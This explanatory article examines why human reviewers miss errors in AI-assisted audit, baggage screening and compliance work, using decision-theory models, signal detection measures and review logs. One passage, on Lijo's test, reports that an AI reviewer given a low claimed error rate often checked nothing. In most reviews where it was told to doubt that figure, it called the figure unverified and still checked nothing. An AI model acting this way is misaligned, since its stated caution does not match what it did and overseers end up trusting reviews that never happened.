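# Human reviewer error with AI tools in audit, safety inspection and compliance review

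## How AI-assisted review works and how it goes wrong

In AI-assisted review, a person (the reviewer) checks material that an AI tool has already extracted, flagged or judged, and decides whether to accept, correct or reject the result. The AI suggestion is whatever the tool shows the reviewer, such as a value, flag, score, draft or verdict. Auditors, safety inspectors and compliance staff increasingly work this way, and their employers count on them to catch the tool's mistakes, but they miss some. A reviewer may never look at the evidence that would have exposed a mistake, or may look at it and draw the wrong conclusion. A remedy for one of these failures may not help with the other.

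### Three settings

An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts are free of errors large enough to mislead the people who rely on them. Many figures in those accounts are managers' estimates, such as what a building would sell for, what a lawsuit will cost or how many loans will go bad. Suppose the managers value an office block at £40 million, and an AI valuation tool uses rents, recent sales and interest rates to estimate £38.5 million, with a plausible range of £36 million to £41 million. Because the managers' figure is within the range, the auditor could accept it without further checks. The auditor could also read the leases, look up the sales the tool used for comparison and ask the managers about empty floors. If the largest tenant has given notice and neither the managers nor the tool took that into account, both values are too high, and their agreement is not evidence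 that the estimate is sound. If the auditor accepts the estimate, investors and lenders will have overstated accounts and the audit firm may be penalised. Rejecting a sound estimate usually does less harm, but it still adds days of work and causes a dispute with the client. The auditor may not learn for years whether the decision was right, since only a sale establishes the building's price.

The numbers are invented, but software of this type can be part of a real audit system. The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), wrote *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) for audit firms. The guidance lists components that estimate provisions (sums a company sets aside for likely future costs) among the possible parts of an audit system.

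At an airport checkpoint, a screener has a few seconds for each X-ray image of a bag. Detection software draws a frame around any region that resembles a weapon or an explosive, and leaves most images unmarked. The screener can also examine the rest of the image, change the contrast, call up a second angle if the machine provides one, and send the bag for a hand search. A needless search takes a few minutes and annoys a passenger, while a missed weapon can reach the aircraft. A search shows at once whether the frame was justified, but usually nobody finds out about a knife in a bag that the screener has cleared.

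Compliance reviewers often just confirm that a figure in a database matches the document it came from. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment based on this task. Each participant saw a table from a company report and a statement, for instance that the company's 2020 Scope 3 emissions were 533 according to the AI, and had to mark the statement correct or incorrect. (Scope 3 covers greenhouse-gas emissions from a company's value chain, excluding its own operations and the electricity it buys.) The 2,784 participants were online workers, not compliance professionals, and the researchers wrote the "AI" statements themselves to control which ones were wrong. The evidence was on the same screen as the statement, whereas in an office it may be a hundred pages into a PDF. A wrong figure that gets through can end up in a regulatory filing or an investor's rating,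 and in every dataset that copies from the first one. Unlike the value of an office block, the figure has a right answer that anyone with the document and the definitions can establish.

### How widely audit firms use such tools

By late 2026, the four largest accountancy firms had all launched or announced audit work using AI agents or other integrated AI. An agent is a program that carries out multi-step tasks with some autonomy. The business journalist Alkan reports that in April 2026 EY gave agents part of its analysis of journal entries, the individual bookkeeping records behind a set of accounts. The agents run inside the platform that EY's staff use for some 160,000 audits a year, a figure that includes audits whether or not an agent worked on them. EY expects agents to support every stage of an audit by 2028. KPMG has built agents into its own audit platform, Deloitte launched an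 agent platform in 2025, and PwC has promised to integrate AI throughout its audits of the 2026 calendar year.

In 2026 KPMG also had 100 AI agents review the financial statements of a company in the FTSE 250, an index of mid-sized British listed companies, while a human team audited the same company in the usual way. KPMG's UK head of audit, Cath Burnet, said the agents' results agreed with the normal audit in most cases (Ingham, *KPMG says AI auditors nearly as good as humans in FTSE 250*, 2026). KPMG assessed the experiment itself, and it did not name the client or identify the cases where the two audits differed. Staff instructed the agents, supplied data from earlier audits, checked the work as it went along and signed off the results (Kobie, *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme*, 2026).

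Surveys give a less consistent picture of the profession as a whole. In one by the research company IDC, 66% of more than 1,000 audit and accounting professionals said that AI was part of their firm's strategy, in wide use in selected functions, or in a pilot, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Audit firms embed AI while tightening validation controls* (2026). DataSnipper's *AI Report 2026* (2026) puts the share who have integrated AI into their daily work at only 13%. A software vendor backed each survey, and the two figures conflict less than they seem to, because a firm with a strategy document and one pilot would count towards the 66%. Adoption looks higher among internal audit teams, which check their own employer's controls. The research firm Gartner (2026) polled 161 chief audit executives in May and found that 93% reported some use of AI. In figures Gartner (2026) published in August,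 60% of respondents were using it to draft audit issues, ratings or reports.

There are no official counts of AI use, and firms are unaware of some of the use by their own staff. In Thomson Reuters' *Actionable insights for tax and audit firm leaders*, 35% of professionals at tax and audit firms say they use AI tools their firm has not authorised, which leaves no log of what the tool received. The safest summary is that the biggest firms have put AI into their standard audit software, while everyday use elsewhere ranges from routine to none.

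Adopting AI tools also changes the reviewer's job. Auditors have traditionally tested a sample of transactions, but AI tools can go through all of them. The FRC warns that the evidence on each item may then be less conclusive than evidence from traditional detailed testing, so a reviewer may face more results with less evidence behind each. The change affects junior staff most. Marc Welters, who chairs the Dutch professional body for IT auditors, told Alkan that AI arrives first in the reconciliations and document reviews on which juniors used to train, so they will increasingly judge machine-generated findings instead of doing those procedures themselves. According to Acts Online's *IFIAR* (2026), a 2026 report by the International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators names the risk that auditors accept a tool's output without enough professional scepticism, the questioning attitude that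 auditing standards require. *IFIAR* (2026) describes the report's observations as not exhaustive, and the warning does not show how often reviewers make this mistake.

### Four outcomes and the names for the errors

A suggestion is right or wrong, and the reviewer accepts or rejects it. That gives four outcomes, which Beck and colleagues set out in a table much like this one:

| | The suggestion is right | The suggestion is wrong |
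|---|---|---|
| **The reviewer accepts it** | A correct result stands | A mistake gets through (undercorrection) |
| **The reviewer rejects it** | A correct result is lost (overcorrection) | The reviewer catches the mistake |

The undercorrection rate is the share of wrong suggestions that the reviewer accepts, and the overcorrection rate is the share of right suggestions that the reviewer rejects. Overall accuracy combines the two and can hide a high undercorrection rate. If a tool makes 1,000 suggestions and 50 are wrong, a reviewer who accepts everything unread reaches 95% accuracy with an undercorrection rate of 100%. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, four of the seven tables that counted towards the score carried a wrong suggestion, so accepting everything would have given 43% accuracy. Readers can therefore judge little about a reviewer from an accuracy figure unless they also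 know the prevalence, which is the share of reviewed items that are defective.

The table omits the case in which a reviewer rightly rejects a figure but replaces it with another wrong one. The record then shows a correction, but the document still contains an error.

Research on automation divides the mistakes that get through review into two types. A commission error is acting on a wrong suggestion, as when an auditor adopts an inflated valuation or a compliance reviewer confirms a wrong number. An omission error is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it. For example, a screener might clear a bag with a knife in it because the software drew no frame around the knife. The reviewer takes the lack of a flag as a sign that nothing is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on AI risks, notes that studies of aviation and monitoring tasks found both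 types with older automation that did not use AI.

An omission error can occur even when the tool's output is accurate. The FRC gives the example of a tool that finds and summarises the lease clauses in contracts. An auditor mistakes the output for a summary of the whole contracts, looks no further, and misses obligations for which the company should have set money aside.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself. It shows in a pattern of decisions. A single accepted mistake rarely proves it, because a careful reviewer with good reasons to trust a tool will also accept a wrong suggestion now and then. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of the European Union's AI law, notes that establishing a psychological bias in court usually takes many data points, though a legal dispute may involve only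 one decision.

The opposite tendency is under-reliance, which means giving a tool's suggestion less weight than its accuracy warrants. An auditor who redoes every calculation of a tool that is almost never wrong loses the time the tool was supposed to save, and may replace good figures with worse ones. A single rejected suggestion is weak evidence of under-reliance. In the emissions experiment, one table came with a correct figure that only someone familiar with two different ways of calculating Scope 2 emissions could recognise as correct. Beck and colleagues found that just 21% of participants judged it correctly. Many of the others may have lacked the accounting knowledge rather than distrusted AI.

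### One wrong figure, accepted in two ways

Suppose a tool extracts a company's Scope 2 emissions for 2025 and returns 4,120 tonnes. In the source table, the 2025 column shows 4,120 for "energy: fuel burned on site" and, in the row below, 2,870 for "energy: purchased electricity". The reviewer's instructions explain that Scope 2 covers purchased electricity, so the right figure is 2,870.

One reviewer finds 4,120 plausible for a company of that size and confirms it without opening the table. This is a reduced-checking error, a wrong decision made because the reviewer did not examine evidence that would have shown the mistake. Another reviewer opens the table, reads the instructions and both rows, wrongly concludes that fuel burned on site belongs to Scope 2, and also confirms 4,120. This is a misreading error, a wrong decision made even though the reviewer looked at enough evidence to make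 the right one. Both reviewers leave the same record in the file, a confirmed figure with a name beside it.

These two errors need different remedies. A link that opens the table at the right page might well have prevented the first reviewer's error by making the check almost effortless. It would not have helped the second reviewer, who already had the table open and needed a clearer label or a better grasp of the definitions. Both kinds of error occur in the other settings. A screener may never look outside the frame that the software drew, or may look at the knife and mistake it for the spine of an umbrella. An auditor may leave the leases unopened, or may read the tenant's notice and not see how it affects the valuation. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, names biased judgement and limited attention among five bottlenecks in human supervision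 of AI. The paper is from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

Reviewers can check less without being at fault. The FRC accepts that review may be less extensive where a tool has consistently produced good output in testing and staff know how to use it, and no audit firm could afford to repeat everything its software does. The error occurs when the reviewer skips evidence that would have revealed a mistake. Whether skipping it was unreasonable depends on how often the tool is wrong, how much effort a check takes and how much harm a missed mistake does.

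The line between the two errors is also not always clear, as the emissions experiment illustrates. Participants caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or scope, but only 31% of figures that broke one of the task's rules, such as the requirement that a figure cover the whole company. Someone who accepts figures without looking at the table will miss all three kinds of mistake. If participants ignored the table about equally often for each kind, this can explain a miss rate of at most 18%, the rate for wrong digits, so most of the rule-breaking figures must have got past people who did look at the table. Some of those people will have misunderstood the rules. Others may never have read them, although Beck and colleagues had printed them at the foot of every screen, and that would be a reduced-checking error even though they looked at the table.

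## Theory: two reasons a reviewer accepts a wrong result

Theorists have mostly studied misreading errors and reduced-checking errors separately. In statistical models of judgement, the reviewer already has all the evidence and only has to combine it with the tool's suggestion. In economic models of effort, the reviewer draws sound conclusions from whatever they see but must decide how much to look at.

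### Combining the reviewer's evidence with the tool's

Bayes' rule sets how far new evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds. The reviewer multiplies the odds that a claim is true by how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about a rare disease, and the same arithmetic works for payments. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. The paperwork makes an auditor suspicious of 70% of fraudulent payments and 1% of honest ones, and an AI tool flags payments at the same rates. Either signal is therefore 70 times likelier for a fraudulent payment than for an honest one. The odds of fraud start at 1 to 999, and one signal raises them to 70 to 999, a probability of 6.5%. If the auditor and the tool both react, and do so independently,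 the second signal multiplies the odds by 70 again. They are then 4,900 to 999, a probability of 83.1%.

The two signals together might justify an accusation, though neither would alone. A tool's value to a particular reviewer can therefore be very different from its value when used alone. Amin and colleagues prove that the ratio between these two values can be anything from zero upwards, so a benchmark score for the tool alone is a poor guide to how much it will help an experienced auditor.

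Even an ideal reviewer is sometimes wrong, because evidence can point to fraud when a payment is honest. About 17% of the payments with both signals are honest, and an auditor who challenges one of them has still read the evidence correctly.

The 83.1% figure is correct only if the two signals are independent. If the auditor and the tool both react to the same odd invoice number, the tool's flag adds no evidence, and the right probability is still 6.5%. An auditor who multiplies by 70 twice will still believe 83.1%. Treating overlapping evidence as independent is called correlation neglect. Experiments have found it in people who combine information from several sources, and Amin and colleagues cite work by Enke and Zimmermann as a demonstration.

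Correlation neglect can also make a reviewer too confident that an item is sound. In the office block example, the managers and the valuation tool may have worked from the same schedule of rents. An auditor who treats the tool's agreement with the managers as independent evidence may well close the file.

### When assistance makes decisions worse

Amin and colleagues measure the quality of decisions by expected loss, the average cost of being wrong. For squared error and a family of similar measures (Bregman losses), they prove a simple identity:

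*improvement from assistance = value of the AI's information − penalty for misusing it*

The value is the amount by which an ideal reviewer's loss would fall if they added the AI's signal to what they already knew. It is never negative, because an ideal reviewer can ignore a useless signal. The penalty is the average distance, on the same scale, between the decision an ideal reviewer would make from both signals and the decision the actual reviewer makes. If the penalty is larger than the value, the reviewer does worse with the tool than without it. Under-reliance also adds to the penalty. A reviewer who ignores the tool but otherwise decides perfectly has a penalty equal to the value, and so gains nothing.

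The model's baseline is an unaided reviewer who makes the best possible use of their own evidence. Real reviewers also misjudge evidence when they work alone, so a negative result in the model does not prove that a particular reviewer would be better off without the tool.

An invented example shows how correlation neglect can make a reviewer less accurate with a tool than without it. An auditor has eight independent and equally informative pieces of evidence about a building's value, and general market knowledge equivalent to another eight. The tool reports an average of four pieces, three of which the auditor has already seen. If the auditor's expected squared error without the tool is 100, an ideal reviewer would use the tool to reduce it to 97.9. The gain is only 2.1 because the one new piece is mixed with three old ones. An auditor who treats the tool's estimate as independent counts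 three pieces twice, which raises the error to 104, or 6.1 above the ideal reviewer's.

The result depends on the overlap, which is the share of the tool's evidence that the reviewer already has. In the model, a tool with an overlap below one half always helps, even if the reviewer double-counts. Above one half, the tool does harm unless it is strong enough. In the invented case the overlap is three quarters, and the tool would need more than eight pieces of evidence to help. With that many, it would do better alone than with the auditor. Amin and colleagues find that, in general, when overlap is high and the tool is more accurate than the unaided reviewer, leaving the reviewer out gives the lowest error. This finding covers only average error, not who answers to investors for a wrong valuation.

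Amin and colleagues argue that overlap depends mainly on the field and stays roughly constant as AI improves, provided that the AI keeps drawing on the same pool of sources. For example, a valuation model that processes more leases and sales will pick up old and new information in about the same proportions as before. New kinds of data, such as records of who enters the building, could change those proportions. Amin and colleagues have not measured overlap in any field, so it is unclear whether it is above or below one half for audit or inspection tools.

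### How much checking is worth the time

So far the reviewer has had all the evidence in view. In most offices, somebody has to open the document and find the right line. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models how long a sensible person would spend doing this. Lijo takes the mathematics from B. O. Koopman's search theory, set out in a 1946 report for the US Navy and a 1957 paper, and credits him.

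Suppose an AI draft contains at most one error that matters, with probability *q*. If there is an error, finding it takes κ minutes on average, and the chance of finding it in the next minute stays the same however long the reviewer has already looked. The chance of having found it after *V* minutes is then

1 − exp(−*V*/κ)

With κ = 5, a reviewer finds 63% of errors in five minutes of checking, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen, so each extra minute yields fewer errors than the one before.

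A found error costs *R* minutes to repair. A missed one costs *c* minutes later, for whoever has to deal with it, and *c* is larger than *R*. The expected total time for checking, repairs and missed errors is

*V* + *q* × [(chance of finding it) × *R* + (chance of missing it) × *c*]

Finding an error saves *c* − *R* minutes. After *V* minutes, one further minute of checking finds an error with a probability of about (*q*/κ) × exp(−*V*/κ), so the expected saving from that minute is

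*q* × (*c* − *R*)/κ × exp(−*V*/κ)

Checking pays as long as this is more than one minute. The saving is greatest at the start, when *V* is zero and the exponential term is 1. If it is below one minute even then, checking never pays. That is the case whenever the tool's error rate *q* is below the threshold

κ/(*c* − *R*)

Above the threshold, the reviewer should stop when one more minute saves exactly one minute, which happens at

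*V* = κ × ln(*q* ÷ threshold)

Lijo's example has κ = 5 minutes, *R* = 10 minutes and *c* = 600 minutes, which is an error that takes ten hours to put right. The threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. The formulas then give these results:

| Tool's error rate | Best checking time per draft | Drafts that go out with an error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 0.85% |
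| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% |

As the tool improves from 30% errors to 1%, the work gets much faster, but just as many errors go out (last column). A reviewer who stops when another minute of checking is no longer worth the time always stops at the same remaining risk, whatever the risk was at the start. A better tool reduces the errors that go out only once its error rate is below this threshold, and the reviewer then doesn't check at all. Above the threshold, fewer errors go out if they are quicker to find or if missing them has worse consequences. For instance, halving κ to 2.5 minutes halves the threshold to 0.42%.

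The errors that reviewers still let through are reduced-checking errors, since more checking would have found most of them. Finding them would have taken more time than the errors themselves waste, so they are not evidence of carelessness.

The constant 0.85% depends on some of the model's finer assumptions. If the reviewer stops at the first error found, for example, the rate of missed errors falls from 0.84% when the tool's error rate is 2% to 0.60% when it is 30%. More seriously, the model leaves out misreading errors, because it assumes that anyone who looks for long enough will find the error. The compliance reviewer who wrongly thinks that fuel burned on site belongs to Scope 2 could study the emissions table for hours and still confirm the wrong figure.

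### Overrating the tool

The formulas assume that the reviewer knows the tool's error rate. Suppose the tool gets 20% of drafts wrong, but the reviewer believes it gets only 2% wrong. The reviewer would check each draft for 15.8 minutes if they knew the true rate, but instead they check for 4.3. They also find fewer errors, which reduces repair time by almost a minute. In total, they spend about 12 minutes less on each draft.

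Meanwhile, the share of drafts that go out with an error has risen from 0.85% to 8.5%. That is 7.6 more errors per 100 drafts. Each error loses 600 minutes, so the added loss is 45.8 minutes per draft, or 33.5 minutes after subtracting the 12.3 minutes saved. In general, a reviewer who underestimates the error rate by a factor *m* loses κ × (*m* − 1 − ln *m*) minutes per draft, provided they still do some checking. In this example, they do some checking if the true error rate is above 8.5%. If it is between 0.85% and 8.5%, they check nothing and the loss is smaller.

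A manager who looks only at time sheets will think the over-trusting reviewer is more productive. The opposite mistake does much less harm. A reviewer who thinks the tool errs ten times as often as it does loses about 7 minutes per draft, so someone unsure of a tool's error rate does better to guess high. The exact losses depend on the exponential curve, but Lijo proves that for any detection curve, a reviewer who overrates the tool never checks more than one who judges it correctly, and never lets fewer errors through.

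Lijo also tested the model, but with an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, instead of a person. It checked short briefs that gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies. Each brief was correct or contained one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong period. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups were enough to check a whole brief. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes lost and each missed error as 10 hours lost. A full check therefore counted as 27 minutes and would save time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs were wrong.

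When Lijo gave the AI reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but the increase was not gradual like the one in the table. In 96% of 120 reviews, it looked up either none of the nine lines or all of them. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in about three quarters of reviews, and at 10% or more it always checked all nine lines.

Lijo then tested the AI reviewer on 40 drafts from a set in which 30% were wrong. When the reviewer was told the true rate, it let no errors through. When it was told that the rate was 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft and left a wrong figure in 22.5% of the briefs. By the time estimates in its instructions, it saved 21 minutes of checking per draft and caused 135 minutes of later work. Lijo also tried adding an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of the 40 reviews with this instruction,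 the AI reviewer wrote that the 3% figure was unverified and then checked nothing.

The software logged every lookup, so the test can distinguish the two kinds of error. In these three sets of reviews, the AI reviewer corrected the wrong figure all 20 times it looked up a line that exposed the error. All 16 errors that got through were in reviews where it had not looked up such a line, so they were all reduced-checking errors. However, matching a figure to a line of accounts leaves little room for misreading, and few human reviewers work from a stated price for each minute and each mistake. The test supports the reasoning behind the model, but it is not evidence of how much people check.

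### Choosing what to attend to

In Lijo's model the reviewer decides only how long to look. In rational inattention, a broader economic theory, people also decide what to look at. *Rational Inattention*, a review in the *Journal of Economic Literature*, explains that the theory assumes people cannot process all the available information but can choose which pieces to attend to. In the usual version, attention takes effort in proportion to how much uncertainty it removes. Economists can test the theory on records of people's choices.

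Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, in *Human and Machine*, use it to work out how a machine's prediction changes a person's decisions, errors and effort. The person has to say yes or no to something that is either good or bad, and starts with some belief about how likely it is to be good. If that belief is close enough to 0% or 100%, they decide without looking further. Otherwise, they gather just enough information to reach a fixed level of confidence, and their accuracy does not depend on their starting belief. When attention is harder for them, that level is lower and they decide without looking more often. This resembles Lijo's result.

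The machine in the model gives accurate but sometimes incomplete information. For example, it might test one of two requirements perfectly and leave the other to the person. *Human and Machine* shows that this help always improves overall accuracy but can increase one type of error.

In an invented example, worked out with the formulas in the *Electronic Companion* by Boyacı and colleagues, a compliance office receives 1,000 licence applications, of which 300 meet both requirements. Reviewers examine each one until they are 90% sure of their decision. Working alone, they wrongly approve 25 applications and wrongly refuse 75. The office then buys a tool that tests one requirement and correctly rules out 500 applications. Of the remaining 500, 300 qualify, so reviewers now start with a 60% expectation that an application qualifies, instead of 30%. They again review until they are 90% sure,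 and they wrongly approve 31 applications and wrongly refuse 19. Total errors fall from 100 to 50, but wrong approvals rise by a quarter, because reviewers who expect most applications to qualify approve them more readily. The model's accuracy measure counts both errors equally, so an office that fears wrong approvals most could be worse off with the tool even though accuracy improves.

A tool can also make people work harder. *Human and Machine* finds that this happens when they are most constrained, for instance by time pressure. A hurried reviewer who thinks almost no applications qualify will refuse them all unread. If a tool reports that a few meet the first requirement, the reviewer may find those few worth reading.

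Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, extend this work to many more situations. They prove that when there are only two possibilities, such as sound or defective, AI advice never lowers the average quality of decisions, even if the advice is noisy, provided that the person knows how reliable it is. With three possibilities, quality can fall. In their example, a treatment helps some patients a little, helps others a lot and harms the rest. The advice can make a doctor confident enough to stop ordering tests that would have improved the decision. With four possibilities, advice can also draw attention away from the distinctions that matter most. They also show that wherever such harm is possible, making the advice gradually more informative can first lower quality and then raise it.

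These results matter for auditors, who usually face more than two possibilities. A provision may be sound, carelessly estimated or deliberately understated, and each calls for a different response. Nobody in these models is biased or mistaken about the tool. Chen and colleagues leave effort out of their measure of quality because an outsider judges the decision and seldom sees the effort. The person who stops checking may be content with the result, since they save effort and someone else bears the consequences of the worse decision.

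### Where the two reasons meet

A false belief about a tool links the two accounts. The reviewer misjudges the evidence about the tool's reliability and so examines too little of the evidence about the item. Accepting the wrong figure is then a reduced-checking error caused by a mistake of judgement. How overconfident people are about AI tools is a question for experiments.

It takes a lot of evidence to justify not checking. In Lijo's example, checking is worthwhile only if the error rate is above 0.85%. To be 95% confident that a tool is below that rate, someone would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. Thirty clean drafts show only that the error rate is probably below 9.5%. Unchecked drafts are no evidence either way, although a reviewer who has passed hundreds of them without complaint may count them as successes.

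A reviewer with accurate beliefs may check just as little. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) describes the choice between working out an answer and accepting the AI's. A person who wants to save effort accepts the AI's answer even if their own would be more accurate, as long as the gap is small enough. Suppose an analyst is right 90% of the time and the tool 85%. If being right is worth 100 minutes of effort to the analyst, the five extra points of accuracy are worth 5 minutes. If working out the answer takes 10 minutes, it makes sense for the analyst to accept the tool's answer.

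A reviewer's decision not to check may not be sensible for anyone else. The reviewer in Lijo's model considers all 600 minutes lost to a missed error. If a reviewer personally bears only 60 of those minutes, because other departments deal with most of the consequences, their threshold error rate for checking rises from 0.85% to 5/50, or 10%. If the tool gets 5% of drafts wrong, they check nothing, and the organisation loses an average of 30 minutes per draft to missed errors. The best amount of checking would have reduced the total time lost to about 14 minutes per draft, including the checking itself.

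A colleague might care about all 600 minutes but believe that the tool errs in only 0.5% of drafts. This colleague also checks nothing, so the organisation loses the same 30 minutes. Telling both reviewers the true error rate would get the colleague to start checking, but would make no difference to the first reviewer, who already knew it. The first reviewer would start checking if missed errors had worse consequences for them, or if errors took less than half as long to find.

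Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, study this conflict of interest in a more general model. Workers choose whether to give a task to an AI tool and how hard to check its output. One version of the model uses the same exponential curve for finding errors. The employer gains more from success than the worker does, loses more from failure, and bears less of the effort. Every worker acts rationally and knows how good the tool is. Access to AI never leaves workers worse off by their own measure, but some become less valuable to their employer because they delegate too much and check too little.

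Huang and colleagues find that a tiny difference in the ability to spot errors can separate a worker who checks the AI's output from one who passes it on unchecked. The tool therefore widens the gap between good and poor checkers. Improving the tool can even make some workers less valuable to their employer, because they start delegating work that they used to do well themselves.

Speed and accuracy results often cannot show whether people accepted a wrong result because of false beliefs or low personal stakes. Lijo discusses an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a task they had chosen because GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, handled it badly. Without AI, consultants took 37.7 minutes on average and 84.5% got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it took 26.2 minutes, and 60.0% were right. They may have trusted GPT-4 too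 much, or they may have judged its reliability correctly and decided that an exercise for researchers was not worth another ten minutes. Lijo notes that an experiment could distinguish these explanations by varying the stakes or by telling participants how often the model fails at the task.

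## Measuring which kind of error occurred

A wrong decision in a file does not show whether the reviewer looked at the evidence. Researchers have to infer that from patterns across many decisions, records of how people worked, or experiments that change the conditions of the work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes whether the evidence was available, whether the person noticed it and how they interpreted it. A reviewer who never opens a source cannot notice anything in it, but one who opens it may still overlook the relevant line or misunderstand it. Overlooking the line and misunderstanding it are both misreading errors.

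### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

In signal detection theory, the hit rate *H* is the share of defective items that the reviewer calls defective, and the false alarm rate *F* is the share of sound items that the reviewer calls defective. When the items are AI suggestions, the undercorrection rate is 1 − *H* and the overcorrection rate is *F*.

In the theory, each item gives the reviewer some amount of evidence of a defect. The amount varies from item to item along a bell curve. Defective items give more on average, but the curves for sound and defective items overlap. The reviewer calls an item defective if the evidence passes a threshold. If both curves have the same spread, the two rates determine how far apart the curves are and where the threshold lies:

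*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(80%) is 0.84 and *z*(10%) is −1.28. Sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the averages of the two curves. The criterion, *c*, is zero when the threshold is halfway between those averages, and positive when the threshold is higher, which means the reviewer needs more evidence before objecting.

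| Reviewer | Hits | False alarms | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| B | 60% | 4% | 2.00 | 0.75 |
| C | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |

B misses twice as many defects as A, but their sensitivity (*d′*) is nearly the same. On these figures, B can tell sound from defective items almost as well as A but flags items less readily. C misses as many defects as B and raises as many false alarms as A, so C's sensitivity is lower.

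C's low *d′* could come from misreading documents or from not opening them. C may open every document but be confused about some of the definitions. Or C may read as well as A but open only five documents in seven, and flag one in ten of the rest on a hunch, whether or not they are defective. In the second case, C's hit rate is five sevenths of 80% plus two sevenths of 10%, which is 60%, and the false alarm rate stays at 10%. Both cases give the same *d′* and the same *c*.

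The criterion is no more reliable as a guide. If A stopped opening a quarter of the documents and accepted those items unread, hits would fall to 60% and false alarms to 7.5%. That gives a *d′* of 1.69 and a *c* of 0.59, as if A had become both less able and more reluctant to object. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review, describes a similar effect in baggage screening: when targets are rare, people report fewer of them and also look at fewer of the objects in each image.

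### Do the usual measures hold up?

If *d′* measures ability alone, it should not change when people merely become more cautious. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) tested this in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* with 31 certified airport screeners and 128 simulated X-ray images, half of which contained a prohibited item. The screeners judged half of the images as they would at work. For the other half, they were told to pass a bag only if they could recognise every object in it as harmless.

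The researchers excluded ten screeners who hardly changed their behaviour from the comparison. Among the rest, hits on items familiar from training rose from 79% to 90% under the stricter instruction, and false alarms rose from 9% to 25%. Their *d′* fell from 2.25 to 2.01 for familiar items and from 1.63 to 1.27 for unfamiliar ones, as though caution had made them worse at recognising weapons.

The likely culprit is the assumption that both curves have the same spread. Some prohibited items are obvious and others are very hard to recognise, so the evidence probably varies more among dangerous bags than among harmless ones. Another measure allows for this:

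*dₐ* = √(2 ÷ (1 + *s*²)) × [*z*(*H*) − *s* × *z*(*F*)]

Here *s* is the spread for sound items divided by the spread for defective ones, and when *s* is 1 the formula reduces to *d′*. With *s* set to 0.6, a value from earlier research, *dₐ* for familiar items was 2.03 under the normal instruction and 2.08 under the strict one, a difference easily explained by chance. The researchers then estimated *s* directly by having 124 screeners rate their confidence in each decision, and the average was 0.54. A third common measure, *A′*, estimates sensitivity with no stated assumption about the curves, but it failed in the same way as *d′*.

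With *s* at 0.5, A has a *dₐ* of 1.88 and B only 1.43, so B now looks like a weaker reviewer and not just a stricter one. Sterchi and colleagues recommend comparing hits and false alarms first. If one reviewer has more hits and fewer false alarms than another, no formula is necessary. If one reviewer has more of both, they suggest calculating sensitivity with *s* at 0.5 and at 1, and they warn that the right value may differ between tasks. Document review could well have its own value of *s*.

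### Records of what the reviewer opened

Software can log which sources a reviewer opened and for how long. Suppose an office knows that 100 of a tool's suggestions were wrong, and its logs give these counts:

| | Source opened | Source unopened | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer caught the mistake | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Reviewer accepted the mistake | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

If the sources were sufficient to expose the mistakes, 12 of the 40 accepted mistakes are misreading errors and the other 28 count as reduced-checking errors. The misreading rate is 12 out of 72, or 17%, because reviewers opened the source in only 72 of the 100 cases and could not have misread the others. Dividing by 100 would make the rate fall when reviewers opened fewer sources, even if they read no more accurately.

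The counts also give a rough forecast of how well different remedies would work. If reviewers opened every source and still misread one in six, about 17 mistakes would get through instead of 40. If training eliminated misreading but reviewers opened no more sources than before, 28 would get through. The first forecast assumes that the unopened cases are no harder than the opened ones. That may be wrong, since reviewers tend to have a reason for opening a source, such as a figure that looks odd.

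Logs can misclassify errors when the event they record doesn't show whether the reviewer checked the relevant evidence. If a reviewer opens a PDF but stays on the first page when the relevant table is on page 94, a log of opened files would make a reduced-checking error look like a misreading error. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), a study of AI chatbots that cite sources, recorded rates of about 22% for hovering over a ChatGPT reference and 12% for clicking on one. Counting hovers as checks would therefore give a checking rate almost twice as high as counting only clicks.

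Averages can also mislead. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), which logged the sources people used to check AI answers to six questions, 82 participants consulted outside sources on every question and 63 on none. An average would describe someone who checked only some of the questions, which was not typical of the group. It also helps to separate the cases in which the AI was right from those in which it was wrong, as *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) does. With one way of displaying the AI's uncertainty, participants clicked links for 20% of wrong answers and 12% of right ones, so they directed some of their effort to the answers that needed checking. Without any such display, the two rates did not differ significantly.

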